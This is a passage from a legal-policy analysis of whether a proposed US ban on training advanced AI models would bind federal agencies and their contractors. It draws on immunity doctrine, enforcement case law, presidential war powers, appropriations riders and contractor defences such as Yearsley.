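The Alberta Law Reform Institute's *The Presumption of Crown Immunity* (1994) describes an odd result of the federal rule. Prosecutors accused several uranium producers, including two owned by the federal government, of fixing prices. In 1983 Canada's Supreme Court held that the competition statute did not bind the two government corporations. The private companies had no such protection, but a federal minister had been a "prime mover" in setting up the cartel, and the government thought it unfair to prosecute only the private companies, so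 it dropped all the charges. A government that encouraged companies to help it build a forbidden AI model could likewise find it hard to prosecute them.

### New Zealand makes drafters answer the question

New Zealand's default looks stricter than Britain's. Under the *Legislation Act 2019*, an Act binds the Crown only if legislation "expressly provides" for it, so necessary implication is not enough. But the Legislation Design and Advisory Committee advises that legislation should bind the Crown unless there are good reasons against it. According to the committee's *Applying an Act to the Crown*, every Act must state whether it binds the Crown, and the usual clause is "This Act binds the Crown". Drafters can make narrow exceptions, as in the Arms Act 1983, which leaves out the armed forces and the police.

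In New Zealand, a bill that binds the Crown may need the Crown's consent to pass. RNZ (2022), the public broadcaster, reported that this applied to a bill on plain language in official documents, which included a clause binding the Crown. This is rarely an obstacle for the government's own bills, but an opposition member who wanted an AI ban to cover the defence force might need the government's permission.

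### The argument over the default

The best argument for immunity is that governments do things private citizens don't, and laws written for citizens can obstruct that work. *Lord Advocate v Dumbarton District Council* (1989) arose when the Ministry of Defence closed off part of a road without the local councils' permission while improving the security fence around the submarine base at Faslane in Scotland. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the planning and roads statutes did not bind the ministry. If they had, local planners could have delayed security work at a military base because Parliament had forgotten to include an exemption.

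A drafter can avoid that problem without a general presumption. Britain's main statute on workplace safety binds the Crown, but a minister can exempt the Crown by order for "the safety of the State". This lets the government exempt itself quickly if the drafters overlook something. In an AI ban, though, a minister could use such a power to authorise a programme that the legislature meant to stop.

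Supporters of immunity also argue that it protects public money, because time limits on lawsuits and rules that protect debtors can stop a government from collecting what it is owed. The Alberta Law Reform Institute surveyed a decade of Canadian cases and found that claims by the Crown as a creditor were among the most common. It doubted that this revenue was necessary to keep the government running, and pointed out that the Crown can bear a loss more easily than an individual. The argument is even weaker for AI, because a ban on training models would not stop the government from collecting anything it is owed.

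Punishing the state is also odd because the state would be punishing itself. In the 1946 Australian case that established the presumption against criminal liability, Justice Owen Dixon pointed out that a fine on the Commonwealth would go into its own treasury, and that the government could cancel it anyway. This is a reason to choose different penalties, but it doesn't justify letting the government do what the statute forbids. The drugs clause in Britain's Health Act replaces the Crown's criminal liability with a court declaration. Several Australian workplace safety statutes go further and make the state itself criminally liable.

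Taylor argues in *Commonwealth v Western Australia and the Operation in Federal Systems* that critics of the presumption of government immunity confuse a government's immunity from its own legislature's statutes with its immunity from those of another government in a federation. The second kind is easier to defend because it can stop one elected government from controlling another. That defence doesn't help a federal agency seeking immunity from a ban passed by Congress.

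The main argument against immunity is equality before the law. The English jurist A. V. Dicey wrote in 1885 that every official, from the Prime Minister to a tax collector, answers for unlawful acts like any other citizen. In 1948 the legal scholar Glanville Williams called the Crown's immunity from statutes "a gap made in the 'rule of law'". Dicey was writing about the personal liability of officials, so his principle supports prosecuting the researchers in case A more directly than it supports covering their agency. Canada's Supreme Court has applied the idea to the state itself, observing that special treatment becomes harder to justify as the government does more of what private persons used to do. This reasoning applies well to training large AI models, since companies lead the field. A laboratory that trained a model only to design nuclear weapons would have a better claim to different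 treatment, because designing them is not something private persons used to do.

People should also be able to tell from a statute whether it applies to them. In *Black*, even the Prison Service misread the smoking ban. A misreading would be more serious under the Sanders-Casar bill, which carries long prison terms. A researcher at a federal laboratory could read "no person or entity" and reasonably fear prosecution, while the agency's lawyers insisted that the ban did not cover the agency.

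Critics of immunity also point out that a legislature can always write an exemption where the government needs one. It can just as easily write a clause that binds the government, so the default matters mainly when a statute includes neither.

When laws bind the government by default, legislators are more likely to decide openly whether to exempt it, because anyone who wants an exemption has to put it in the bill. Under the opposite default, an exemption can go unmentioned, as it did with the English smoking ban. In December 2005 a House of Commons committee noticed that neither the ministers presenting the bill nor its explanatory notes had mentioned Crown immunity, and it called these omissions "extraordinary". The government replied that it had seen no need to mention the immunity because legislation doesn't usually bind Crown land. Silence can also be deliberate. The Office of the Parliamentary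 Counsel advises drafters that it "will achieve the right result" when the policy is to leave the Crown out, so a member of Parliament can't tell from a bill's silence whether the omission was intended.

Reversing the default doesn't guarantee careful thought either. The Alberta Law Reform Institute asked the drafting offices in British Columbia and Prince Edward Island, which had reversed its default in 1981, and found that neither had a standard procedure for considering whether a new statute should exempt the Crown. Exemptions can also become routine. In British Columbia, statutes that set up government corporations commonly exempt them from company law, and every AI bill could similarly exempt the defence ministry. New Zealand's practice of requiring an explicit statement either way is probably the best at making drafters think, though even there they can come to include the statement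 out of habit.

The two defaults also differ in what happens when legislators forget to say whether a law binds the government. If the default is immunity, the government can still do what the law forbids everyone else to do, and the people with most reason to object may have little influence over the legislature. If the default binds the government, an agency may lose a power it needs, but it has lawyers and a minister who can ask for an amendment. The Alberta Law Reform Institute expected agencies to do that, and it reported "no untoward results" in the two provinces that had switched to this default.

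The difference is greater in the United States, because the President can veto bills. If Congress forgot to cover federal agencies in an AI ban, it would need the President's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to correct the mistake. If the default bound agencies, a President who wanted an exemption would have to persuade Congress to pass one.

For an AI ban, the safer default is to bind the government. Doing so by mistake could still cause problems, for instance if the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence had to wait months for permission to hold the models it must test. But drafters can foresee that need and write the exemption at the start. If they forget to cover the government, an amendment might come too late to stop an agency from developing a model.

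Congress could amend the definition of "person" in the Dictionary Act instead of defining the word in each ban. This would change the word's meaning across federal law unless Congress limited the amendment to future statutes. Prince Edward Island limited its reform in this way, so later amendments bind the Crown even though the older Acts they amend do not. The same confusion would arise in the United States if Congress added an AI ban to an old statute.

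## Enforcing a ban against a federal agency

Even a ban that names federal agencies may leave nobody able to punish one that ignores it. In the 1980s, the Energy Department admitted that two federal pollution statutes required its uranium processing plant at Fernald, Ohio, to have permits. But when Ohio tried to fine the department for past violations, the department argued that Congress had never agreed to let a state punish a federal agency, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that argument.

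### Consent has to be unmistakable

Sovereign immunity protects the federal government from suit unless Congress waives it by statute. A statute's context can be enough to show that "person" includes an agency, but a waiver must be "unmistakably clear" in the statute's own words. If those words are ambiguous, the government keeps its immunity, whatever members of Congress said in debate.

The Fernald case, *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), depended on the difference between coercive fines, which build up for as long as an agency disobeys a court order, and punitive fines, which are for something the agency has already done. The department accepted that it could owe coercive fines but denied that it could owe punitive ones. Ohio sought $250,000 in penalties, according to the Environmental Law Reporter.

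Ohio had a good textual argument, because both statutes let citizens sue "any person", expressly including the United States, and let judges impose civil penalties in those suits. But the sections that set the penalties applied to a "person", and the general definition of that word did not include the United States. Justice Souter concluded that citizens could sue the government but judges could not impose those penalties on it.

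Ohio also warned that agencies would not comply unless they risked punishment. Souter thought this too pessimistic, because an agency that defied an injunction would face mounting fines, and its officials might go to jail for contempt. His answer is reasonable for pollution, where a court order can still prevent much of the harm, but it is weaker for AI training, because an agency could finish a forbidden model before any judge ordered it to stop. Under the rule in *Ohio*, the agency would then owe nothing for it.

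Congress reversed the result for hazardous waste less than six months later, but did not change the Clean Water Act. The Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992 added every federal department and agency to the hazardous-waste statute's definition of "person" and waived immunity from both kinds of fine. The *Joint Explanatory Statement of the Committee of Conference*, written by negotiators from the two houses, says agencies were meant to face "the full range of available enforcement tools". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to use a formal complaint against a federal facility if it would use one against a private company for the same type of violation. It also had to inspect federal facilities every year and charge the agencies for the inspections. The President kept the power to exempt particular facilities.

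Even then, Congress gave the Energy Department a three-year delay on most of the new fines for storing waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous. The department often had no way to treat this waste and had said it needed that long to plan. The Pentagon might ask for a similar delay in an AI ban, and could train several generations of models in that time.

When a law is drafted less thoroughly, courts may disagree about what it allows. The Clean Air Act counts federal agencies as persons, but that didn't settle whether they can be given punitive fines. The Sixth Circuit decided in 1999 that the act allows such fines, and the Eleventh Circuit decided in 2003 that it doesn't.

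The justices were more willing to find a waiver in the consumer credit case, *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz*. Reginald Kirtz had a rural housing loan from the Agriculture Department. He alleged that he had repaid it by mid-2018, but that the department kept telling a credit-reporting company he was behind on payments, even after he pointed out the mistake. The Fair Credit Reporting Act counts agencies as persons and lets consumers recover damages from "any person" who wilfully or negligently breaks its rules.

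The Justice Department argued in its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* that Kirtz had found no waiver in the text. Justice Gorsuch, writing for a unanimous Court, answered that Congress can waive immunity either by saying so outright, as it did in the Bankruptcy Code, or by creating a right to sue and making clear that the right extends to governments. The definition of "person" and the right to sue together did the second, although they were in different sections and neither mentioned immunity.

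The credit statute in *Kirtz* also makes it a crime for "any person" to obtain consumer information under false pretences. The government argued that Congress could not have meant to allow the prosecution of federal agencies, so "person" must exclude them in the criminal section, and therefore in the sections on damages too. Gorsuch accepted the point about the criminal section for the sake of argument, but he refused to extend it to the damages sections because "absurdity is not contagious". An AI ban with criminal penalties could therefore define "person" once, to include agencies, and a judge who would not allow the Pentagon to be prosecuted could still enforce the civil sections against it.

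This works only if the ban has civil provisions. Sanders and Casar's summary lists prison and the corporate death penalty but doesn't mention civil suits. If their bill only defined "person" to include agencies, it would cover the Pentagon without giving anyone a claim for damages. Damages would be a poor remedy anyway, since the sponsors want to prevent a catastrophe rather than compensate its victims.

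Congress could instead let the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence fine other agencies. In 1997 the Justice Department accepted that the EPA may do this under the Clean Air Act. It saw no constitutional problem because the President could still settle any dispute between the agencies. But a President who wanted the forbidden model could settle the dispute in the Pentagon's favour. The new department probably couldn't sue the Pentagon, because the Justice Department has maintained since the 1980s that one executive agency cannot sue another.

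### Asking a judge to stop the work

An outside opponent would do better to seek an injunction, which is a court order to stop. Congress consented to such suits in 1976, when it amended the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, to waive immunity from suits for "relief other than money damages". A judge can set aside an agency's decision if it is "not in accordance with law". The plaintiff would have to challenge a specific decision, such as the approval of a training run, rather than the agency's AI research in general. The Act doesn't apply to the President personally or to what the military does in the field in wartime, but neither exception would protect a laboratory in the United States.

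Judges have stopped large federal projects. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a federal agency could not complete a dam on which Congress had spent more than $100 million. The dam would have wiped out the snail darter, a three-inch fish, and the Endangered Species Act flatly forbade agencies to do that, so the Court refused to weigh the loss of the species against the money already spent. Congress exempted the dam from the Act the following year.

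The Navy did better in *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982). It had been firing weapons into the sea off Puerto Rico during training without the permit the Clean Water Act required. The Court agreed that this was illegal, but held that the trial judge could let the training continue while the Navy applied for a permit.

The Sanders-Casar bill's ban on superintelligence is a flat prohibition, like the rule in the dam case. The system of plans and approvals that Roll Call describes is closer to the Navy's situation, so a judge might let an agency without approval keep training AI while it applied. Judges also give great weight to what military officers say about the effects of an injunction. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Court lifted restrictions on naval sonar exercises, which environmental groups believed were harming whales, mainly because admirals testified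 that realistic training was essential.

Before a judge considers any of this, the plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the agency has caused or is about to cause, and that a court order would remedy. This would be a serious obstacle, because everyone shares the risk of an AI catastrophe and judges are reluctant to hear a complaint that any citizen could make. The harm is also in the future. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law under which they expected the government to intercept their calls. They lost 5–4 because they could not show that interception was "certainly impending". A plaintiff who feared a model that did not yet exist would have to predict a longer and more disputed chain of events.

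A rival company might find it easier to show an injury. If the ban stopped the company from selling an agency a model that the agency then built itself, the company could point to lost business, which judges have long accepted as an injury. But it would also have to show that Congress meant the ban to protect interests like its own, and an AI ban is meant to protect the public rather than anyone's sales. Congress could help other plaintiffs show an injury by requiring agencies to publish a list of the large models they train. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Court held that voters had standing because they could not get information a statute entitled them to see.

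Even a plaintiff who has standing can lose because the relevant facts are secret. In the 1970s the Navy built bunkers in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons, and local opponents sued because the Navy had not prepared an environmental impact statement about storing them there. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the Court accepted that the environmental statute applied to the Navy. But because the information was classified, the Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store nuclear weapons at the site. Nobody could prove a violation, so the Court called the Navy's compliance "beyond judicial scrutiny in this case".

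Anyone who sued to stop a classified training run would have trouble proving that it violated the ban, because only the agency would have the logs showing how many operations the run had used. The government could also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security. The judge may have to dismiss the case if it can't proceed without that evidence.

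### Prosecuting the people who did it

An agency's employees can face criminal penalties even when the agency itself can't. In *California v. Walters* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1985), the Los Angeles city attorney prosecuted the Veterans Administration and its head over hazardous medical waste from a hospital. Both sides agreed that the case was really against the United States. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the charges because Congress had not clearly waived the government's immunity.

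Three civilian engineers who developed chemical weapons for the Army, William Dee, Robert Lentz and Carl Gepp, were less fortunate. They were managers at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. In May 1983 a safety inspector warned Lentz and Gepp that a roof might collapse on their stocks of dimethyl polysulfide, left over from a cancelled weapon. They did nothing, and four months later a corner of the building fell in and crushed several drums, which leaked into the floor drains. Lentz and Gepp also had staff dump chemicals on the ground, and Gepp had them dump hazardous chemicals into sumps. Lentz and Dee left chemicals in another disused laboratory for years, despite repeated warnings.

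The engineers argued that, as federal employees, they shared the government's immunity, because the hazardous-waste statute punished only a "person" and its definition of the word did not then include the United States. In *United States v. Dee* (1990), the Fourth Circuit found "no merit" in this. The definition began with "an individual", and prosecutors had charged the three men as individuals. They could be convicted if they knew the chemicals were hazardous, even if they didn't know they were committing a crime. The court upheld their convictions, but the penalties were light. The trial judge had suspended their sentences and given each man three years' probation and 1,000 hours of community service.

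*Environmental Crimes*, an article on the liability of federal employees, describes a similar case in which an Army civilian at Fort Drum, New York, was indicted the same month, June 1988, for illegally disposing of old paint. He faced 42 counts, and the jury found him guilty of failing to report the disposal. When Congress made agencies subject to fines in 1992, it kept criminal penalties for employees and ruled them out for agencies. It also exempted employees from civil fines for acts within their official duties.

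*Dee* is strong authority that a federal job does not confer immunity, but it gives less support for imprisoning researchers who follow their superiors' orders. The Army had detailed rules on hazardous waste, and the three men admitted knowing those rules, so they were disobeying their employer as well as the statute. The researchers in case A, by contrast, would be carrying out their agency's own project.

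Prosecution also depends on the administration. A President who approved the project could tell the Justice Department not to bring charges, and could pardon everyone involved before leaving office. Without a pardon, the next administration could still charge the researchers, since prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges. The President would be at much less risk, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. United States* (2024) that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for their official acts.

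### When an official's order makes a crime lawful

Government lawyers could also argue that the researchers committed no crime. Under the "public authority" justification, a general criminal statute may not apply to an official carrying out a lawful government function. For example, an undercover police officer who buys heroin is not guilty of possessing it. The argument resembles *Nardone*'s discussion of police officers and speed limits, but it protects the individual official rather than the agency.

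The best-known example is a July 2010 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch its official legal advice. A federal statute forbids Americans to kill other Americans abroad. David Barron, the office's acting head, wrote that it did not forbid a drone strike on Anwar al-Awlaki, an American whom the government considered a leader of al-Qaeda in Yemen. Barron reasoned that Congress had not meant to criminalise killings that would be lawful acts of war. He accepted that public authority does not excuse everything officials do, and that whether it excuses a particular act depends on the statute.

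In 1994 the same office had advised that another statute, which makes destroying a civil aircraft a federal crime, did apply to government personnel. The United States had been giving Colombia and Peru flight data that they could use to shoot down aircraft suspected of carrying drugs, and the office warned that American officials who supplied the data might be guilty of aiding the crime. The administration had already suspended the assistance, and Congress passed an exemption later that year.

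An AI ban is more like the aircraft statute. Soldiers kill people lawfully in war, so a general law on killing plausibly leaves room for that, but a ban meant to stop anyone from building a certain kind of system leaves much less room for exceptions. A government lawyer who wanted to approve the project could still point to the sponsors' speeches about Big Tech. Drafters could reduce this risk by writing that no order from a superior authorises a violation. Even then, researchers who had relied on a written opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel would probably escape conviction, because judges dislike letting the government punish people for following its own official advice.

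### Whether Congress can forbid a weapons programme

A President might go further and claim that Congress has no power to forbid the project. The Constitution makes the President commander in chief, and some lawyers infer that Congress cannot restrict how he defends the country. In August 2002 Jay Bybee, then head of the Office of Legal Counsel, argued in a memorandum that for this reason the federal law against torture could not apply to interrogations of enemy fighters that the President had ordered. The Justice Department withdrew the memorandum in 2004. To defend an AI project, the President's lawyers would argue that a rival country was close to a decisive military system and that no statute could stop the commander in chief from matching it.

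The case for Congress is much stronger. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, maintain a navy, make rules for the armed forces and decide what to spend on them. The President commands the forces that Congress chooses to provide, and choosing their weapons seems to be part of providing them.

The leading case on such conflicts is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he feared would leave troops short of weapons. The Court ruled against him 6–3. Judges now usually follow Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which reasoned that a President who defies a statute has his power "at its lowest ebb" and can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress may not limit.

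Presidents rarely win in court when they claim the power to disregard a statute. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), a naval captain had followed orders to seize ships sailing from French ports during an undeclared war with France, though Congress had authorised seizures only of ships sailing to them. The Court made the captain pay damages. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court did allow a President to disregard a statute on whether passports could list Israel as the birthplace of Americans born in Jerusalem. It held that only the President can decide which foreign states and borders to recognise. No one has shown that the President has similar exclusive power over weapons research.

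Historical practice also supports Congress's position. In *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (2008), Barron and Martin Lederman, another former lawyer at the Office of Legal Counsel, reviewed two centuries of conflicts over war powers. They found that presidents seldom claimed a right to override statutes on the conduct of war until after the Second World War.

The courts would therefore very probably uphold a ban on developing new models, even at a weapons laboratory (perhaps a 95% chance). They would be less likely to uphold a clause ordering commanders to shut down a system during a battle, because directing troops in combat is the part of the President's power that Congress has the least authority to control.

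### Cutting off the money

Congress can avoid some of these difficulties with an appropriations rider, a clause in a spending law that forbids agencies to use public money for a stated purpose. A rider usually names the agencies or the funds, so nobody has to argue about the meaning of "person". Under the Antideficiency Act, an agency that spends money in breach of a rider must report the breach to Congress and the President, and an official who knowingly and wilfully breaches it can go to prison for up to two years. But nobody appears to have gone to prison under the Act, and here too the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

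The dispute over the Wolf Amendment shows how an administration can resist a rider. In April 2011 Congress barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using their funds to work bilaterally with China "in any way". Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled both budgets, wrote the rider. President Obama signed it into law, but in May the science office held talks with Chinese officials in Washington. John Holdren, the office's director, told Wolf's subcommittee that the rider could not limit the President's power to conduct diplomacy.

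The Office of Legal Counsel backed Holdren in September. It advised that the President alone controls diplomacy, and that Congress may not use its power over spending to take that control away. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, disagreed. It found that the science office had breached the rider by spending about $3,500 on the talks, and so had violated the Antideficiency Act. It declined to treat the rider as unconstitutional without a court ruling.

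No one was prosecuted, and no court ruled on the dispute. Congress retaliated by cutting the science office's budget for the next year by about a third. It also renewed the restriction but added an exception for activities that the agencies certified as posing no risk of passing on sensitive technology.

A President would have a weaker constitutional argument for ignoring a rider on AI than for ignoring one on diplomacy, because Congress has far more authority over weapons research. A large training run also costs much more than $3,500, so an agency would find it harder to pay for one without the appropriations committees noticing. But riders usually lapse after a year, and an agency may have other money that the rider doesn't cover. Congress's best response to a violation is to cut the next budget, and by then the agency could have finished the model.

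### How public bodies behave when someone regulates them

None of this would matter much if agencies nearly always obeyed the law voluntarily, but in the 1980s people doubted that they did. A 1990 Congressional Research Service report cites a 1983 Washington Post article headlined "Toxic Waste Laws: U.S. May Be Biggest Violator".

The political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro made a more careful comparison in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016). They expected public bodies to violate regulations more often than companies do. A public body can't always raise prices to pay for compliance, because voters and elected officials object. It can also appeal to politicians when a regulator puts pressure on it. Konisky and Teodoro also expected regulators to punish public bodies less, since taxpayers would pay the fines.

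They tested this using Clean Air Act records from 2000 to 2011 for more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals, and Safe Drinking Water Act records from 2010 to 2013 for more than 4,200 water utilities. Some facilities were public and others private, and the analysis adjusted for other differences between them.

| Public facilities compared with private ones | Power plants and hospitals | Water utilities |
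|---|---|---|
| Violations | 9% more likely to be out of compliance | 14% more health violations |
| Other violations | 20% more likely to commit a high-priority violation | 29% more likely to commit a monitoring violation |
| Punishment after a violation | 20% less likely to pay a fine | 3% less likely to face formal enforcement |

Most of these differences support the theory, but they are modest, and the gap in formal enforcement against water utilities is too small to matter much in practice. Other research on water is mixed. A 2008 study of American water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec found little difference between public and private owners after adjusting for location and water source. *National Trends in Drinking Water Quality Violations* (2018), by Maura Allaire, Haowei Wu and Upmanu Lall, covered 17,900 systems from 1982 to 2015 and found that private ownership was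 associated with better compliance, though it was not designed to test Konisky and Teodoro's theory.

The public facilities in this research mostly belonged to cities and other local bodies, which can't claim federal sovereign immunity or classify their records. A federal agency is harder to punish than a town's waterworks, so the gap could be wider for an AI ban. But a large AI project would attract much more attention from Congress and the press than a missed water test. The evidence is a good reason not to rely on voluntary compliance, but we can't use it to estimate how often a weapons laboratory would break a ban.

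### Case A in court

Suppose the ban in case A defines "person" to include federal agencies, so that the agency's project is plainly illegal. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, the training run would take about 347 days, so opponents who knew about it would have most of a year to stop it.

If the project were public, its opponents would probably ask for an injunction. The illegality would be easy to prove, so the agency's lawyers would concentrate on standing. A judge might well accept that a rival company or a disappointed vendor had been injured, but the agency could appeal and ask to keep training in the meantime. The chance that a court order would stop the work in time is perhaps 1 in 3. If the ban said only "no person or entity", the opponents would also have to persuade the judge that it covered the agency, and their chance of doing so was estimated earlier at 2 in 5. That would reduce their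 overall chance to roughly 1 in 8.

If the project were classified, the chance would be closer to 1 in 50, since an outsider would need both a leak and a judge willing to act on it. Fear of prosecution might then do more to stop the project than a lawsuit could. After *Dee*, a researcher couldn't assume that a government job would protect her, and she might refuse to take part without a written legal opinion. Some of her colleagues would refuse even with one. But an administration determined to finish the model could replace researchers who refused, or promise pardons.

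Drafters could improve these odds by adapting the annual inspections in the hazardous-waste law. Inspectors with security clearances could visit the government's large computing centres and report to the congressional intelligence committees as well as the President. Yearly visits could miss a training run that takes less than a year, so the inspectors would need to come every few months or monitor the machines continuously. Congress could then cut off funding while the agency was still training the model.

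## Whether contractors share the government's position

In cases B and C, a university or a company trains the model for the government. Neither can use the agency's best argument in case A, because both are plainly persons under the Dictionary Act, and working for an agency doesn't make them agencies. As Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes explained in 1922, the government's immunity from suit doesn't pass to those who act in its name.

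Sanders and Casar's summary makes no exception for contractors, and Stan does not mention one when describing the charters that companies would need. A contractor that wanted to train a forbidden model would therefore need either an exemption written into the ban or a defence that judges already recognise.

### The defence of doing what the government asked

In the 1930s the federal government hired a construction company to build dikes in the Missouri River to make it easier to navigate. As expected, the diverted river washed away almost 100 acres of the Yearsley family's farm, and the family sued the company. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company owed them nothing, because a contractor acting for the government is liable only if it exceeds its authority or if that authority "was not validly conferred". The government had the right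 to wash away the land, as long as it paid for it, and had delegated the work by contract. The Yearsleys could seek compensation from the government instead.

Lawyers call this protection derivative immunity. Campbell-Ewald, an advertising company, claimed it in *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016). The Navy had hired the company to send recruiting texts, and Jose Gomez, who had not agreed to receive them, sued under a federal law that forbids automated texts without the recipient's consent. According to Justia's *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the Navy had authorised texts only to people who had opted in, so the company had exceeded its authority and lost the protection.

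The Navy was not subject to the texting statute, so Campbell-Ewald was liable for something its client could have done freely. An AI ban that didn't cover federal agencies could likewise make their contractors liable. But the company had also disobeyed the Navy, so the Court didn't have to decide what happens when a contractor breaks a federal law by following the government's instructions.

Contractors' lawyers still found the decision encouraging. The law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts (2016) concluded that the defence now applied to contractors generally, not only to those on public works, and that it was a shield "from suit". Such a shield protects a company more than a defence to liability does, because the company can avoid a trial.

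The second conclusion turned out to be wrong. GEO Group, a private prison company, runs an immigration detention centre in Aurora, Colorado, for the federal government. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, alleged that GEO made detainees clean shared areas without pay and punished those who refused with up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. He said this violated a federal ban on forced labour. GEO answered that its contract authorised the policy. The trial judge found that GEO had devised the policy itself, and the company tried to appeal before trial.

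Appeals courts had split 5–3 on whether a contractor that loses a *Yearsley* argument before trial can appeal immediately, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's order taking up *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2025). In February 2026 the justices ruled against GEO without dissent, so such a contractor must wait until the case is over to appeal. Justice Kagan wrote in her opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that *Yearsley* "will never shield unlawful conduct". She explained that an immunity protects a defendant whether or not it broke the law, whereas a contractor that relies on *Yearsley* is arguing that it acted lawfully.

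The ruling removes one source of delay for someone suing an AI company over a banned model. The company would have to hand over documents, and perhaps stand trial, before a higher court considered whether the Pentagon's instructions excused it. The government could still withhold classified evidence.

### Whether an agency can authorise what Congress has forbidden

If the ban covers the agency, the agency's approval almost certainly does not protect its contractor. Kagan wrote that a contractor loses its protection if it "acted under an illegal authorization", and an official who may not train a model has no power to authorize someone else to train it. Under the same principle, the naval captain in *Little v. Barreme* was liable for following unlawful orders.

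The answer is less obvious if "person" doesn't include the agency. In *Yearsley*, the government could validly authorise the flooding because it had the right to flood the land itself. A company could argue that an agency free to train a model may also hire someone to train it. Its opponents would reply that the agency is free only because the ban doesn't apply to it, and that a contracts officer has no power to exempt the company, which the ban does cover.

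The Fourth Circuit sided with the contractor in a similar case, *Cunningham v. General Dynamics Information Technology* (2018). A federal health agency had hired the company to inform people about health insurance through automated calls, which are also restricted by the statute in *Campbell-Ewald*. Craig Cunningham received one and argued that the agency could not validly authorise an illegal call. The judges thought his theory would remove the defence whenever a contractor needed it. They asked instead whether Congress had given the agency power to do that kind of work, and found that it had.

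*Cunningham* is hard to reconcile with Kagan's opinion, because its test does not depend on whether the calls were legal and so could protect unlawful ones. In July 2016 the Federal Communications Commission, which administers the statute, ruled that contractors acting as the federal government's agents were not "persons" under it. The commission reversed that ruling in December 2020 and held that they were persons, although the statute's text had not changed.

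The argument against the contractor is stronger, but case B is a closer call than case C. The Energy Department does most of its laboratory work through contractors, and a judge might doubt that Congress meant to leave the department free to train a model while making it a crime for nearly all its scientists to do so. That doubt is weaker in case C, because the Pentagon could more easily train the model with its own staff. If the ban left out agencies and didn't mention contractors, the university might have a 1 in 4 chance of persuading a judge that its work was lawful, and the company perhaps 1 in 8.

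These are civil cases, but the Sanders-Casar bill relies on criminal penalties. Contractor employees facing prison would have to argue that an official's approval made their conduct lawful, or that they honestly believed it did. The second argument worked for Bernard Barker and Eugenio Martinez, two private citizens who broke into a psychiatrist's office in 1971 to look for files on Daniel Ellsberg, the leaker of a secret history of the Vietnam War. Howard Hunt, a White House consultant, had recruited them for what they believed was a national-security operation. In *United States v. Barker* (1976), an appeals court reversed their convictions because they might reasonably have relied on Hunt's apparent authority. Other courts have since mostly required that the official actually had the power to approve the act.

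Congress can also shield contractors from lawsuits retroactively. After the attacks of September 2001, telephone companies helped the National Security Agency intercept communications without warrants, and customers later filed dozens of lawsuits alleging this was illegal. In July 2008 Congress required judges to dismiss the suits if the Attorney General certified that the company had been assured in writing that the programme was lawful and authorised by the President. The Ninth Circuit upheld that protection in 2011. An AI company with a classified contract might reasonably expect similar treatment, which would make the ban a weaker deterrent even if its text plainly covered the company.

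### Rocky Flats

At Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of nuclear bombs, prosecutors charged the contractor but not its client, the Energy Department. The department owned the plant, and the manufacturer Rockwell International ran it from 1975. In June 1989, FBI and EPA agents raided the site on suspicion that Rockwell was breaking hazardous-waste and clean-water laws.

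Rockwell sued the government that September, arguing that it couldn't do its job without breaking the law because there was no permitted place to put the plant's waste. The department replaced it with another company at the end of the year.

In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes, five of them felonies, and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Prosecutors did not charge any individual or the Department of Energy, which they could not have prosecuted. The grand jurors, who had heard evidence for more than two years, wanted to indict people at both Rockwell and the department, but the U.S. attorney refused to sign the indictments. Prosecutors blamed the department's culture for much of what had gone wrong and treated that as a reason not to single out individuals.

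The Rockwell case shows that a contractor can be guilty of a federal crime while doing the government's work at a government plant under government supervision. It's weaker evidence that a contractor would be guilty of a crime for training an AI model that its contract required. The department had hired Rockwell to make weapons, and the illegal handling of waste was a by-product of that work, whereas the contractor in case B is hired to train the model.

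Contractors may also avoid paying financial penalties themselves. Thousands of property owners near Rocky Flats sued Dow Chemical and Rockwell, which had run the plant in succession, for contaminating their land with plutonium. They settled for $375 million in 2016, but taxpayers bore the cost because the Energy Department had promised to indemnify the companies.

The corporate death penalty could be just as ineffective at some national laboratories. Companies that bid to run one often set up a new company for the purpose. When a new company took over the Los Alamos contract in 2018, most of the staff went on doing the same work. If a judge dissolved the operator of such a laboratory, the department could hire another and keep the staff and computers. Stanford University itself holds the contract for SLAC, so the penalty there would mean dissolving the university, which a judge is unlikely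 to do.

### Clauses that settle the matter

Drafters can avoid most of this uncertainty by writing a rule for contractors. The 1986 federal ban on new machine guns makes it unlawful for "any person" to possess one, but exempts possession "by or under the authority of" the United States or a state. "By" covers the agency, and "under the authority of" can cover a company that works for it. Federal regulations accordingly let licensed manufacturers make machine guns to sell to government bodies.

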